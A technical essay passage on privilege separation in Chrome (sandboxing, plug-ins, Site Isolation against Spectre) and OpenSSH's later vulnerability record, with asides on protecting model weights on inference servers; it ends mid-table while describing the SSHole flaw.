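To display a page, the renderer draws it into a bitmap in memory and sends the bitmap to the browser process, which copies it into the part of the window reserved for pages. A captured renderer therefore shouldn't be able to paint a false address over the location bar. The first beta didn't fully prevent this, because a request for drawing drop-down menus could cover any part of the screen. The extra copying added little delay, even though a renderer sends far more data across the boundary than an OpenSSH child does.

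Windows delivers keystrokes and mouse clicks to the browser process, which forwards them to the renderer only if the user is working in the page, so the renderer receives nothing the user types into the location bar.

When a renderer requests a URL, the browser process checks its scheme. Any renderer may request `http`, `https` and `ftp` URLs. The browser process refuses `file` URLs to most renderers, because a compromised renderer could use them to read the user's disk. If the user opens a page stored on the computer, a dedicated renderer displays it.

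Downloads let a web site write to the disk, so the browser process puts them in one designated folder. It also rejects certain file names that Windows treats specially, such as `Desktop.ini`.

Uploads were harder to control. Web mail needs attachments, so the renderer must be able to send some of the user's files, but a compromised renderer that could request any file could steal them all. Chrome treats the user's choice of a file as permission to upload it. When the user clicks an upload button, the browser process displays the file picker and records which file the user selected and which renderer may have it. Dragging a file onto the page has the same effect. The browser process receives the choice directly, so it doesn't have to rely on a compromised renderer to report that the user agreed, and the user doesn't have to answer a second dialog box. Barth and colleagues compare this to the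 "powerbox" in an earlier research browser called DarpaBrowser.

The permission may be broader than the user realises. It lets everything in that renderer send the file to any web site until the renderer exits. Barth and colleagues accepted coarse permissions like this to keep the browser process's checks simple. The browser process treated the renderer as a black box that took in web content and produced bitmaps, and did not try to work out which page inside the renderer had made a request.

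### Testing the division on other browsers' bugs

Chrome had no security record in 2008, so Barth and colleagues examined all 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between 1 July 2007 and 1 July 2008. For each, they worked out what an attacker could gain and which of Chrome's two parts would have contained the faulty code.

| Where the flaw would have been | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Safari | Total |
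| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All flaws** | | | | |
| Renderer | 10 | 40 | 37 | 87 |
| Browser process | 4 | 17 | 12 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| **Flaws allowing arbitrary code execution** | | | | |
| Renderer | 9 | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Browser process | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Unclassified | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The renderer would have contained 87 of the 129 flaws, or 67.4%. Many of these were minor flaws that the sandbox would not have affected, such as a Firefox bug that revealed the address of the page the user had visited before. It is more useful to count only the 54 flaws that allowed arbitrary code execution. Of these, 38 (70.4%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox should have kept the attacker away from the user's files.

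The 70.4% figure includes all five unclassified flaws as failures. This is reasonable because four of them involved ActiveX, Microsoft's browser plug-in technology, and Chrome ran its plug-ins outside the sandbox.

Provos and colleagues' estimate for OpenSSH assumed that bugs are spread evenly over the code. Chromium's renderer had about 59% of the browser's lines, but it would have had 73% of the flaws that Barth and colleagues could classify, and 78% of those that allowed code execution. The comparison is rough, since the lines are Chromium's and the flaws come from other browsers, but it suggests that moving parsers out of the trusted part removes more risk than their share of the code would indicate.

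Barth and colleagues warn that the number of reported vulnerabilities is a poor measure of security. A single Firefox entry for memory corruption often stood for 20 or 30 separate bugs, while makers of closed-source browsers didn't have to report flaws they found themselves. The survey also couldn't count bugs in Chrome's new interface, through which an attacker might escape from a captured renderer. It therefore shows how many old bugs the sandbox would have contained, but gives little evidence of how often a determined attacker would fail.

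Of the 11 code-execution flaws that would have been in the browser process, 8 came from poorly checked inputs to system calls rather than memory corruption. In one, the browser passed a badly escaped parameter to `ShellExecute`, a Windows function that opens files and starts programs. Fixing such bugs requires checking the inputs properly. A larger sandbox wouldn't fix them, because some process with the user's rights eventually has to make the call. Barth and colleagues concluded that their division already provided most of the benefit sandboxing could offer. Eleven flaws are few for such a broad conclusion, but the reasoning about system calls doesn't depend on the count.

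### A bug in the XML parser

One vulnerability tested the design before Chrome's first beta release. XML, a format for structured documents, lets an author define an abbreviation that the parser replaces with other text. The author can also define an external entity, which the parser replaces with whatever it finds at a given address. An attacker can give the address of a file on the user's disk or a page at the user's bank, then use a script to read the inserted text.

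Chromium parsed these documents with libXML, a common library. After building the sandbox, the developers learned that their use of the library left the browser open to this attack. The renderer should have refused to fetch external entities from other origins, but it passed the requests to the browser process unchecked.

Barth and colleagues wrote a test attack. When the entity named a local file, the browser process blocked the request because it used the `file` scheme, so the attack could not read the user's passwords or other confidential files from the disk. When the entity named a page on another web site, the browser process fetched the page, and the attacker's script could read it.

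The developers fixed the bug before the beta. It never allowed arbitrary code execution, so the check on addresses was useful even against a renderer that was merely faulty. But the browser process could not block the second kind of request without more information about the page. An ordinary page may include images from other sites, and a request for a bank's logo looks much like a request for a bank statement.

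### Plug-ins outside the sandbox

Chrome had to run plug-ins, programs from other companies that displayed content the browser couldn't handle itself. The most important was Adobe's Flash Player, which YouTube required at the time. Each type of plug-in had its own process, so a crash wouldn't bring down the browser, but by default that process ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. An attacker who exploited a bug in Flash could therefore install malware without first escaping the sandbox.

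Flash was designed to use the microphone and webcam, store data on the disk and install its own updates. Plug-in makers also assumed that the whole browser would share one copy of their program, so Chrome could not put a copy in every renderer. Chrome had an experimental option, `--safe-plugins`, that ran plug-ins in the sandbox, but they might then misbehave or fail to update. Reis and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that Chrome relied on vendors to secure their own plug-ins.

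The exception took years to remove. Google added a first, partial sandbox for Flash on newer versions of Windows in March 2011, according to Chromium Blog's *A Mini-Newsletter From Your Google Chrome Security Team* (2011). Two months later, a French security company, VUPEN, demonstrated an attack that got past Chrome's defences. VUPEN never published its method, and Google's engineers blamed a bug in Flash, according to Route Fifty's *Google passes the bug after zero-day Chrome hack* (2011). The Pwnie Awards, an annual security prize, credited VUPEN with showing that the Flash sandbox was Chrome's weakest link. Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) describes a winning attack from a 2012 contest that ended by running the attacker's own plug-in outside the sandbox.

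Fully sandboxing plug-ins required a new interface, because the old one, NPAPI, was only a thin layer between the browser and an ordinary program. Google and Adobe spent more than two years moving Flash to the new interface. According to Chromium Blog's *The road to safer, more stable, and flashier Flash* (2012), the new version reached all Chrome users on Windows in August 2012, with a sandbox as strong as the renderer's and about 20% fewer Flash crashes. Other plug-ins could still use NPAPI, which Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) called a leading cause of crashes and security incidents. The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation* scheduled its final removal for September 2015, seven years after Chrome's launch.

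An inference server may need a similar exception for an accelerator vendor's libraries, which are built to access hardware directly and usually can't be rewritten by the operator. Chrome's experience suggests that removing such an exception depends on the vendor's cooperation and can take longer than building the original sandbox.

### One captured renderer could act for every site

In 2008, Chrome usually opened different sites in different renderers, mainly for reliability. A page shared a renderer with the frames inside it, even those from other sites. Chrome also limited the number of renderers, usually to 20, and put new tabs into existing renderers once it reached the limit.

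Separate processes wouldn't have kept sites apart anyway, because every renderer could use all of the user's cookies. Reis and colleagues explain that the web lets a page include images and scripts from any other site, and that the browser sends that site's cookies with the request. If the browser process had refused all such requests, many legitimate pages would have broken.

Several research browsers had tried to separate sites or pages more strictly, and Barth and colleagues argue that each gave up too much compatibility. SubOS isolated every page with a different address, which broke many sites. Tahoma ran each site in its own virtual machine, but a site's owner had to publish a list of the addresses that belonged together. The OP browser gave each page its own protection domain but did not support uploads, downloads or scripts that communicate between frames, so it couldn't run Gmail.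 OP also didn't fully separate sites. If a page included an image from an attacker, OP decoded the image with the page's rights, so a bug in the decoder would let the attacker take over the page.

Wang, Grier and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Multi-Principal OS Construction of the Gazelle Web Browser* that a browser had become an operating system for sites that do not trust each other, and criticised existing browsers, including Chrome, for not being built that way. Reis and colleagues called this work exciting but thought such designs still had trouble with plug-ins and communication between pages.

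Google wanted a browser that people would use for all their browsing. Chromium passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests from the WebKit project, and the developers visited the 500 most popular sites by hand to find and fix problems. Reis and colleagues write that people are unlikely to use a browser that doesn't work with their favourite sites, and so won't benefit from its security. Fisher adds that the team did not control WebKit and lacked the staff to maintain a heavily modified version, which displaying one page's frames in several processes would have required.

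Given those limits, Chrome sensibly put the user's files first. Malicious pages were already installing software on people's computers, and the sandbox could make that harder without any change to the web. This choice was weaker for people whose most valuable data was in a web mail account. Reis and colleagues were already looking for ways to limit damage from plug-ins and to put different sites in separate sandboxed processes, but Chrome did not turn on full separation between sites for most desktop users until 2018.

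## 2018 to 2019: Site Isolation gives each web site its own process

Chrome's 2008 sandbox kept a hostile page away from the user's files, but did little to protect the user's accounts on other web sites. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google closed most of this gap by restricting each renderer process to documents from one site. A site here means a web address's scheme and registered domain, such as `https://example.com`. Google had been working on the change for years when Spectre, a processor flaw made public in January 2018, made it urgent.

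### Attacks between sites

The renderer still enforced the same-origin policy, and a single mistake in that code could let a malicious page read the user's mail in another frame. Such a mistake is called a universal cross-site scripting bug, and an attacker can exploit it without taking over the whole process. Reis and colleagues found 94 such bugs among the reports Chrome received from 2014 to 2018.

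Bugs that might give an attacker full control of a renderer were also common. Chromium's *Site Isolation* overview counts 10, 5, 13, 13 and 15 potentially exploitable ones in versions 69 to 73, including only those that Google's team found or outsiders reported. Developer training, automated testing and cash rewards for bug reports had not brought the number down. Attackers also had fewer easy targets outside the renderer, because Java applets, Flash and NPAPI plug-ins were disappearing from the web.

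To separate sites, Chrome had to draw the frames of one page in several processes. Its developers had considered this impractical while they depended on WebKit. According to Reis (2019), a university lecture titled *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, the work began when Google split its own engine, Blink, from WebKit.

### How Spectre reads memory without a browser bug

A processor may wait several hundred cycles for a value from main memory. Meanwhile, it predicts which way the program will go and executes instructions along that path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. Even so, *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that data loaded along the wrong path remains in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and that a program can detect it by timing its own later reads.

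They give this example:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line is a bounds check, which should prevent the program from reading past the end of `array1`. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid values of `x`, so that the processor predicts that the check will succeed. Then the attacker pushes `array1_size` out of the cache and supplies an `x` far beyond the end of the array. While the processor waits for the size, it proceeds as if `x` were valid. It reads the out-of-bounds byte, multiplies it by 256 and loads the element of `array2` at that index. If the byte is 83, element 21,248 is now in the cache. When the check fails, the processor cancels the calculation, but the element stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible positions, and the position with the fastest read gives the value of the byte.

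Kocher and colleagues also wrote a JavaScript program that read the memory of the process running it. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that on most current processors a program in almost any language with a timer could read all the memory of its own process. Their attacks leaked more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse timer and more than 1,000 from C++. The slower rate is enough to copy a login cookie within seconds or minutes. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about 6,000 years at 10 bytes per second and about 60 years at 1,000, so attacks this slow threaten keys and passwords far more than whole models.

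Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* tells developers to assume that a page's scripts can read everything in their process. It warns that the same problem may affect any program that runs code from several sources and tries to keep them apart within one address space. A trainer that runs researchers' code in the process holding the weights is such a program. An inference server is harder to attack this way because it usually doesn't run its users' input as code.

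### Two attackers

Reis and colleagues define two attackers, both of whom can persuade the user to visit a malicious site.

| Attacker | Abilities | Defences needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory disclosure attacker | Can read all of a renderer's memory, but cannot run arbitrary code or send false requests | Separate processes for separate sites, and a filter that keeps other sites' data out of each process |
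| Renderer exploit attacker | Can bypass the renderer's checks or run arbitrary code in it, read its memory, and lie to the browser process | The same two defences, plus checks in the browser process on every request for a site's data |

A memory disclosure attacker using Spectre is less powerful than one who exploits a renderer bug, but harder to get rid of. Google can fix a bug in the renderer, but not the processors people already own, and chip makers are unlikely to give up speculative execution because it makes processors much faster.

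### Locking a renderer to one site

Before a renderer loads any content, the browser process works out the site from the page's address and locks the renderer to that site. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, a lock to a specific site never changes, even if the renderer crashes and Chrome restarts it. When the user follows a link to another site, Chrome switches the tab to a different renderer.

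Google isolated sites instead of origins, the narrower unit that the same-origin policy uses. For example, `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` is an origin, and its site is `https://example.com`. Pages on different subdomains can set `document.domain` to gain access to each other, and up to 13.4% of page loads changed their origin this way. Several research browsers had separated origins, which would have broken such pages.

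Some documents have to share a process. Two pages from one site that hold references to each other can read and change each other's contents without waiting for a message. If they ran in separate processes, both might change the same object at once, or each might wait for the other forever.

### A page on a.com with a frame from b.com

Suppose the user opens a page on `a.com` that contains a frame from `b.com`. The browser process locks renderer A to `a.com` and gives it the page. When renderer A reaches the frame, the browser process determines that the frame belongs to another site. It then finds or starts renderer B, locks it to `b.com` and loads the frame there.

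Scripts on the `a.com` page must still be able to refer to the embedded frame, so renderer A keeps a placeholder, or proxy, for the `b.com` document. Renderer B keeps one for the `a.com` page. A proxy holds only information that the other process is allowed to have, such as the frame's name, and leaves out the document's full address, which could contain private information.

Each renderer lays out and paints its own document. A separate process combines the results into one picture, so renderer A never receives the image of the `b.com` frame. When the user clicks, the browser process usually uses the layout of that picture to determine which renderer should receive the click. When some visual effects make this difficult, the browser process sends renderer A only the click's coordinates, and renderer A identifies the frame at that position.

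A script on the `a.com` page can still send the frame a message with `postMessage`, a standard web function. Renderer A finds the proxy and passes the message to the browser process, which checks that the stated sender matches renderer A's lock. The browser process delivers the message to renderer B only if B's site matches the intended recipient.

If the `b.com` frame contains another page from `a.com`, that page also runs in renderer A, because the two `a.com` documents may need direct access to each other.

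### Checking requests against the lock

Suppose an attacker takes over renderer A and requests the cookies for `b.com`. In 2008 the browser process would have supplied them, but under Site Isolation it compares the request with the lock and refuses. It applies the same rule to saved passwords, data that sites store in the browser, and permissions such as access to the camera. Cookies that a site has marked as off limits to scripts never enter any renderer.

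A working renderer checks its requests before sending them, so a forbidden request suggests that the renderer is compromised or faulty, and the browser process can terminate it. OpenSSH's monitor likewise exits when its child sends a request that is not currently permitted.

Every kind of request needs this check, and Chrome's developers missed some. In *Site Isolation*, a 2019 conference talk on the same work, Oskov and Reis describe a flaw in IndexedDB, a database that web pages can keep in the browser. The renderer named an origin in each request, so an attacker who controlled a renderer could name any origin and list, read or delete its databases. Google fixed the flaw by removing the origin from the requests, so a renderer could no longer name another site's data. OpenSSH's password check avoids the same problem because it has no field for a user name.

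Another flaw involved `blob:` addresses, which refer to data that a page holds in memory. An attacker could lie about the origin of such an address and get Chrome to run the attacker's script in another site's process. Google paid $8,000 for the report and added a check against the lock. This repair depends on the trusted code making the right comparison each time, whereas the IndexedDB repair removed the need for a comparison.

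### Keeping other sites' data out of the process

Even if a renderer can't read another site's cookies and stored data, it can still receive that site's data over the network. A page on `evil.com` can include an image tag that points to `https://bank.com/account.html`. The browser sends the request with the user's cookies for the bank, and the bank returns the account page. The renderer can't display an HTML page as an image, but by then the page is in its memory, where a Spectre attack can read it.

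As with the XML parser bug of 2008, the browser process can't determine from the request alone whether to refuse it. Cross-origin read blocking, or CORB, therefore examines the response. It runs in Chrome's network code, outside the renderer, and discards certain responses before any of their contents reach the renderer. It covers HTML, XML and JSON because pages normally have no reason to embed these types from other sites as scripts or images. A server can still send a header that allows another site to read its data.

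Servers often mislabel files. Many JavaScript libraries are labelled as HTML, and a filter that relied on the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses and broken many sites. CORB therefore checks the beginning of a response to confirm its type. It blocks a response labelled as HTML if it starts with `<!doctype`, but allows it if it starts with JavaScript code. Because some scripts begin with an HTML comment, CORB tries to skip comments before deciding. In practice it blocks less than 1% of responses, mostly without visible effect.

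When CORB can't determine a response's type, it lets the response through, so a file that is valid as both HTML and JavaScript gets past it. Site owners can get stronger protection by labelling files correctly and sending the `nosniff` header, which makes Chrome rely on the label. The problem is easier for an inference server because none of its clients needs to receive weights.

Reis and colleagues acknowledge that all this may add code to the more privileged parts of the browser. They argue that it need not expose the browser process to more attacks if components such as the network code can move into their own sandboxed processes.

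### Five years of work and a staged release

Site Isolation took five years and about 4,000 changes to the source code. These added or altered about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files, compared with about 4,000 lines for dividing OpenSSH. About 350 people contributed, but 20 of them made 72% of the changes.

Much of the difference comes from features that relied on one renderer being able to reach every frame of a page. Find-in-page, for example, used to search each frame in turn. Now the browser process has to collect results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether another site's frame contains the word. Reis and colleagues list about 30 other features that needed changes, including printing, spellcheck, screen readers and zoom. The list of pages behind the back button also had to change, because it can contain half-completed forms from several sites and each renderer must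 receive only its own site's entries.

Google released the new design in stages, which Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* dates by version:

| Chrome version | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 56 | Web frames inside extension pages moved to separate processes |
| 63 | Users and company administrators could turn on isolation |
| 67 (2018) | All sites on desktop computers got separate processes |
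| 77 (2019) | Desktop protection extended to fully compromised renderers; Android isolated sites that users log in to |

The first stage affected only about 1% of page loads but tested the hardest new component, frames in separate processes. Companies that tried the next stage reported at least 24 early problems. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) reported that by July 2018 isolation was on for 99% of desktop users, and that Google had left it off for the other 1% to monitor and improve performance. It also said that the checks against a fully compromised renderer were unfinished. For about a year after the desktop launch, Site Isolation therefore mainly defended against attackers who could read memory.

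Reis and colleagues received around 20 reports of implementation bugs during the release, none serious enough for them to turn the feature off. With Site Isolation, if a page resized a frame and then sent it a message, the frame might receive the message before the new size. The HTML standard had never guaranteed the old order, so Google advised the few affected sites on how to adapt.

### What users paid in memory and time

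Google compared equal groups of Windows users with and without Site Isolation for two weeks in October 2018:

| Measure | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renderers, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderers, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time to first paint, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
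| Time to first paint, 99th percentile | 14.6 s | 14.8 s |
| First paint after going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |
| First paint after going back or forward, 99th percentile | 4,637 ms | 4,952 ms |

Total memory rose by 9–13%, much less than the number of renderers did, because Chrome divided the same work among smaller processes. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to first show any content. Going back or forward slowed the most, by up to 28%.

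Process sharing kept the number of renderers down. Without any sharing, the heaviest users might have had about 80 renderers instead of 53. When a page includes a frame from `example.com`, Chrome puts it into an existing `example.com` renderer if there is one, even if that renderer belongs to another tab. Full pages in unrelated tabs share a renderer only after Chrome passes a limit based on the computer's memory. Sharing never mixes sites, so it doesn't weaken the separation between them, though one slow frame can delay others from the same site.

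Site Isolation also raised the share of navigations that switch processes from 5.73% to 56.0%. To hide the delay, Chrome starts the new renderer while it waits for the network. It also keeps an unused spare renderer running and locks it to a site when a page needs it. Without the spare, the 2.25% increase would have been 5.1%. Back and forward navigations often load pages from a cache on the user's computer, so there is no network delay to hide the time it takes to start a process. For these navigations, the spare reduced the worst slowdown from 40.7% to 28.3%.

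These averages depend on how people browse. In a test with a single tab open, one gaming site needed ten renderers and used 89% more memory with Site Isolation. Most users have several tabs open, which gives Chrome more chances to share processes.

### The defences it replaced

Before Site Isolation was ready, browser makers tried to make Spectre harder to exploit. They reduced the precision of the clocks that scripts can read, to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond. According to Chromium's *Mitigating Side-Channel Attacks*, Chrome also disabled `SharedArrayBuffer` on 5 January 2018. This feature lets a script's threads share memory, and an attacker can use it to build a precise clock. Disabling it disrupted legitimate programs, including a web version of the design program AutoCAD.

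Making clocks less precise didn't solve the problem, because attackers can repeat or enlarge a small time difference until it is large enough to measure with a coarse clock, and they can use other clocks. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), for example, uses remote timers to measure leaks in the cloud.

The other approach was to change the machine code that V8 generates from JavaScript. Mcilroy and colleagues tried placing a barrier to speculation at every branch, which made a standard benchmark 2.8 times slower. Forcing array positions to stay within bounds even when the processor guessed wrongly caused a 10% slowdown, and a broader version caused 19%. One V8 engineer accidentally removed some of these protections with an unrelated optimisation. The engineers found no workable software defence against variant 4 of the attack, in which the processor reads an old value from memory before a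 pending write has replaced it. A complete defence would also have had to cover millions of lines of C++ in the rest of the browser.

Site Isolation keeps other sites' sensitive data out of a script's process, because the script may be able to read anything there. On platforms where Site Isolation was on, Chrome could drop the V8 protections and restore precise timers and `SharedArrayBuffer`. Chrome kept the V8 protections on other platforms.

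Google later tightened one of these decisions. According to Chrome for Developers' *The deprecation trial for SharedArrayBuffer on desktop Chrome is extended*, Chrome 92 limited `SharedArrayBuffer` to pages that accept stricter rules on what they load. Under those rules, other sites must agree before their content, including the images and scripts that Site Isolation leaves unprotected, can enter the page's process.

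### Did it stop attacks between sites?

Site Isolation should block the 94 universal cross-site scripting bugs from 2014 to 2018 when they target a document from another site, because that document is no longer in the attacker's process. This follows from the design, and Reis and colleagues did not test it by running the attacks.

Chrome received two reports of such bugs in the six months after the desktop launch, down from nine in the six months before, and Site Isolation blocked both of the later ones. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show that the renderer's code had improved, because researchers had less reason to look for bugs that no longer gave access to another site's pages on a desktop computer. Reis and colleagues expected attention to shift to flaws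 in Site Isolation itself and to data it doesn't protect.

### Data and attacks outside the boundary

Cross-site images, video, scripts and stylesheets still enter the renderer of the page that includes them. Chrome could in principle have decoded other sites' images elsewhere and kept them from the renderer, but this would have complicated drawing and required many more separate surfaces. Reis and colleagues mention 14 bugs that let attackers steal images or media from other sites. A site can refuse to supply such files to other sites' pages, but its owner has to set this up.

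Site Isolation does not protect pages within one site from each other. If an attacker takes over a neglected subdomain of `example.com`, that subdomain's pages may share a process with those of `www.example.com`. This matters most for companies that put untrusted content and important accounts under the same registered domain.

Site Isolation also depends on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart. Spectre can sometimes cross that boundary, and Kocher and colleagues used an ordinary program to read another program's memory. Microarchitectural data sampling, a related group of attacks, can also leak data between processes. Reis and colleagues leave defenses against these attacks to hardware makers and operating systems, because a browser has no stronger boundary of its own. Sites also share Chrome's graphics process, which handles data from all of them. According to Chromium's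 threat model, giving each site a separate graphics process is impractical, but Chromium's developers did not believe that an attacker could control speculation there well enough to use Spectre without first running code in the process.

Phones got less protection because they have less memory and usually show one tab at a time, so there are fewer renderers to share. On Android devices with at least 2 GB of memory, Chrome 77 isolated only the sites where users log in, which increased memory use by 3–5%. Devices with less memory got no Site Isolation, and neither did Chrome on iPhones, where it has to use Apple's WebKit.

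## 2003 to 2026: OpenSSH's security record and its further division

OpenSSH kept its 2002 boundary for more than twenty years, while Google moved Chrome's. In 2011 OpenSSH's developers put the unprivileged child in a sandbox that limits its system calls, but the monitor and the child ran the same program until 2025. Researchers have found flaws in the child, in the requests it can send, in the monitor, and in the underlying libraries and hardware. In a few cases the trusted code let the wrong person log in, with no break-in needed. CVE numbers below refer to entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

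### Bugs that stayed in the child

Version 9.1, released in October 2022, contained a double free (CVE-2023-25136), a bug in which a program frees the same piece of memory twice and corrupts the allocator's records. An attacker could trigger it before logging in and make the process jump to an address of the attacker's choice, which is often the first step towards arbitrary code execution. But the bug was in code that the child runs, so even a complete attack would only have given the attacker control of a process confined to an empty directory, with no special rights and access to few system calls. In an undivided daemon, the same bug might have given the attacker root access. OpenSSH's developers doubted that anyone could exploit the bug, and fixed it in version 9.2.

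In 2013, Friedl, who had helped to write the monitor, found a memory error in the code for AES-GCM, an encryption method (CVE-2013-4548). The error affected the process that serves a user after login and might have let users run code with their own rights. Users can normally do that anyway, so the error mattered only where an administrator had restricted a user to certain commands. Provos and colleagues had acknowledged this exception when they rejected a design with three processes.

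The boundary protects less against attacks that only use up resources. Rapid7 (2025) describes a flaw in which the server stored a reply to every "ping" packet until the key exchange finished, so a client could keep sending pings until the machine ran out of memory. The attacker learned no secrets, but other users might be unable to log in.

### Flaws in the requests

In *CVE request*, Moritz Jodeit (2015) reported two flaws in how the monitor handled logins through PAM and traced both to code that OpenSSH had taken from FreeBSD in 2003. To use either flaw, an attacker first had to take over the child process.

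The first (CVE-2015-6563) also required a valid login for some account on the machine. The child's request to start a PAM login included a user name, and the monitor passed this name to PAM even though it had already stored one for the session. An attacker could therefore log in to PAM with their own name and password, then receive a session as the user whose name the monitor had stored. The developers removed the name from the request, so that, like the request for an ordinary password check, it no longer included one.

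The second (CVE-2015-6564) involved the order of requests. According to Canonical's *CVE-2015-6564* (2015), a captured child could get the monitor to release its PAM data too early. The monitor then kept using the freed memory, which an attacker might have exploited to gain higher privileges. The monitor's table of permitted requests should have blocked requests made in a harmful order, but this depended on developers writing correct entries for each new login method.

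A flaw found in 2016 affected the shared memory that let compressed connections survive the change of process at login. OSV's *CVE-2016-10012* (2017) explains that not every compiler enforced the code's bounds check. Compilers may delete a check if the rules of C let them assume it can never fail. Without the check, an attacker who controlled the sandboxed child might have attacked the monitor through the shared memory. In version 7.4, OpenSSH's developers removed compression before login and the shared memory that supported it.

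An attacker would have needed two working attacks to benefit from any of these flaws, one on the child and one on the monitor. The flaws also fit what Lefeuvre and colleagues found about interfaces in other programs, where complex objects caused more trouble than a large number of functions. PAM logins involve several steps and stored state, and the shared memory was full of pointers. None of the flaws was in the much simpler request for a signature.

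### The same kind of race on both sides

A client has 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the kernel interrupts the process and runs a function called a signal handler. The process may be halfway through another job, such as updating its records of free memory, so the handler must not use anything that the job has left unfinished. In the affected versions of OpenSSH, the handler wrote a log message. On Linux systems with glibc, the most common C library there, the logging function allocates and frees memory. An attacker with good enough timing can corrupt the process's memory and run code in it.

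Researchers at the security company Qualys found this flaw in the monitor in 2024 (CVE-2024-6387). According to Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), Mark Dowd had reported the same race in 2006, and OpenSSH's developers had fixed it by making the handler exit without logging. In October 2020, while reorganising the logging code, they accidentally removed the line that ensured this.

The monitor has no sandbox, so a successful attacker gets root without logging in. Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average, or three to four hours, to win the race on a 32-bit Debian system. It also had to guess where glibc was in memory and was right only half the time, so getting root took six to eight hours on average. Qualys had not finished an attack on 64-bit systems when it published, although OpenSSH (2024) thought one was possible. OpenBSD was unaffected because its handler used a safer logging function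 that its developers had written in 2001.

Qualys also attacked version 3.4, as shipped in the first Debian release that turned on privilege separation by default, and obtained root in about a week. So the monitor already contained this race when Provos and colleagues published their estimate. In this attack and the one on the modern version, the process was parsing a public key when the handler interrupted it. The child parses such a key and forwards it to the monitor, which parses it again, so the trusted process still does some of the complicated work that the design moved out of it.

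A week after Qualys published its findings, Solar Designer reported a similar race in the child (CVE-2024-6409). It affected Red Hat's modified versions of OpenSSH 8.7 and 8.8.

| | CVE-2024-6387 | CVE-2024-6409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Monitor | Unprivileged child |
| Affected systems | Versions 8.5 to 9.7 on Linux with glibc | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9; Fedora 36 and 37 |
| Evidence | Qualys obtained root on 32-bit Linux | Code execution possible in principle |
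| What a successful attacker gets | Root, and with it the host key | The rights of a sandboxed process |

Two race conditions, one in the privileged process and one in the unprivileged child, provide the closest comparison in OpenSSH's history of how much privilege separation limits an attack. Both come from the same kind of programming mistake, and the login timer triggers both. An attacker who exploited the race in the child would still need a second flaw, in the interface between the processes or in the kernel, to reach the host key.

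### A backdoor in a library

In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. The cause was a backdoor in xz, a compression package (CVE-2024-3094). A maintainer who used the name Jia Tan had added it after about two years of apparently ordinary contributions.

OpenSSH itself does not use xz, but several Linux distributions had modified its daemon to report its status to systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines. The systemd library they used for this loaded xz's library. The backdoor replaced one of the daemon's cryptographic functions so that anyone with a particular private key could run commands as root without logging in. When Freund found the backdoor, it had reached mainly test versions of the distributions.

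Privilege separation gave no protection against the backdoor because the hostile code was already in the trusted process. Linux loads a program's libraries before the program starts, so the backdoor was in place before the daemon created its first child. In version 9.8, OpenSSH added its own code for notifying systemd, and this code needs no outside library. Writing it was practical because the job was small, unlike the work done by an accelerator vendor's libraries.

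### Logins that the monitor should have refused

Trusted code can also run exactly as written and still produce the wrong result. Rapid7's *Alpine Linux* (2021) describes an example in which the daemon started certain helper programs under another user's ID but could leave them with its own group rights (CVE-2021-41617). This happened only in non-default configurations.

Version 10.3, released in April 2026, fixed an error in how the daemon decided whether to accept a certificate (CVE-2026-35414). An organisation can sign its users' keys with a central key, and each certificate lists the names, called principals, for which it is valid. An account's owner can list the principals allowed to log in. The daemon compared the two lists incorrectly and could accept the wrong certificate if one of its names contained a comma (OpenSSH, 2026).

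To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed an account that listed several principals and a certificate authority that would issue a certificate with some of those names joined by a comma. Most authorities restrict names too tightly to allow this. The flaw also didn't affect certificates set up in the server's own configuration, which is the main method. OpenSSH's notes on the fix mention no attacks.

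The same release fixed another flaw involving user names. If a PAM module changed the user name during a login, PAM and the rest of the daemon could treat the login as belonging to different users. The flaw resembled the one from 2015, but an attacker didn't have to control the child process to exploit it.

SSHole (CVE-2026-123158) was far easier to exploit. On Unix systems, an account without a password often has a `*` in place of a password hash. No real hash looks like this, so no password should match. On a system without PAM, the monitor hashes the typed password with the C library function `crypt` and compares the result with the stored hash. `crypt` also needs a salt, a random value stored with each hash.

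In *sshole* (2026), Özgün Kültekin, who discovered the flaw, traces it to decisions in three projects:

| Year | Project | Change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | musl, a small C library | `crypt` returns `*` when it fails, and soon afterwards refuses passwords longer than 256 bytes | To stop careless programs from crashing, and to stop long passwords from slowing servers down |
| 2016 | OpenSSH | If an account has no usable salt, the daemon borrows one from another account | To hide which accounts exist |
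| 2022 | Alpine Linux, which uses musl | Root's password field changes from `!` to `*` | To allow logins with keys |

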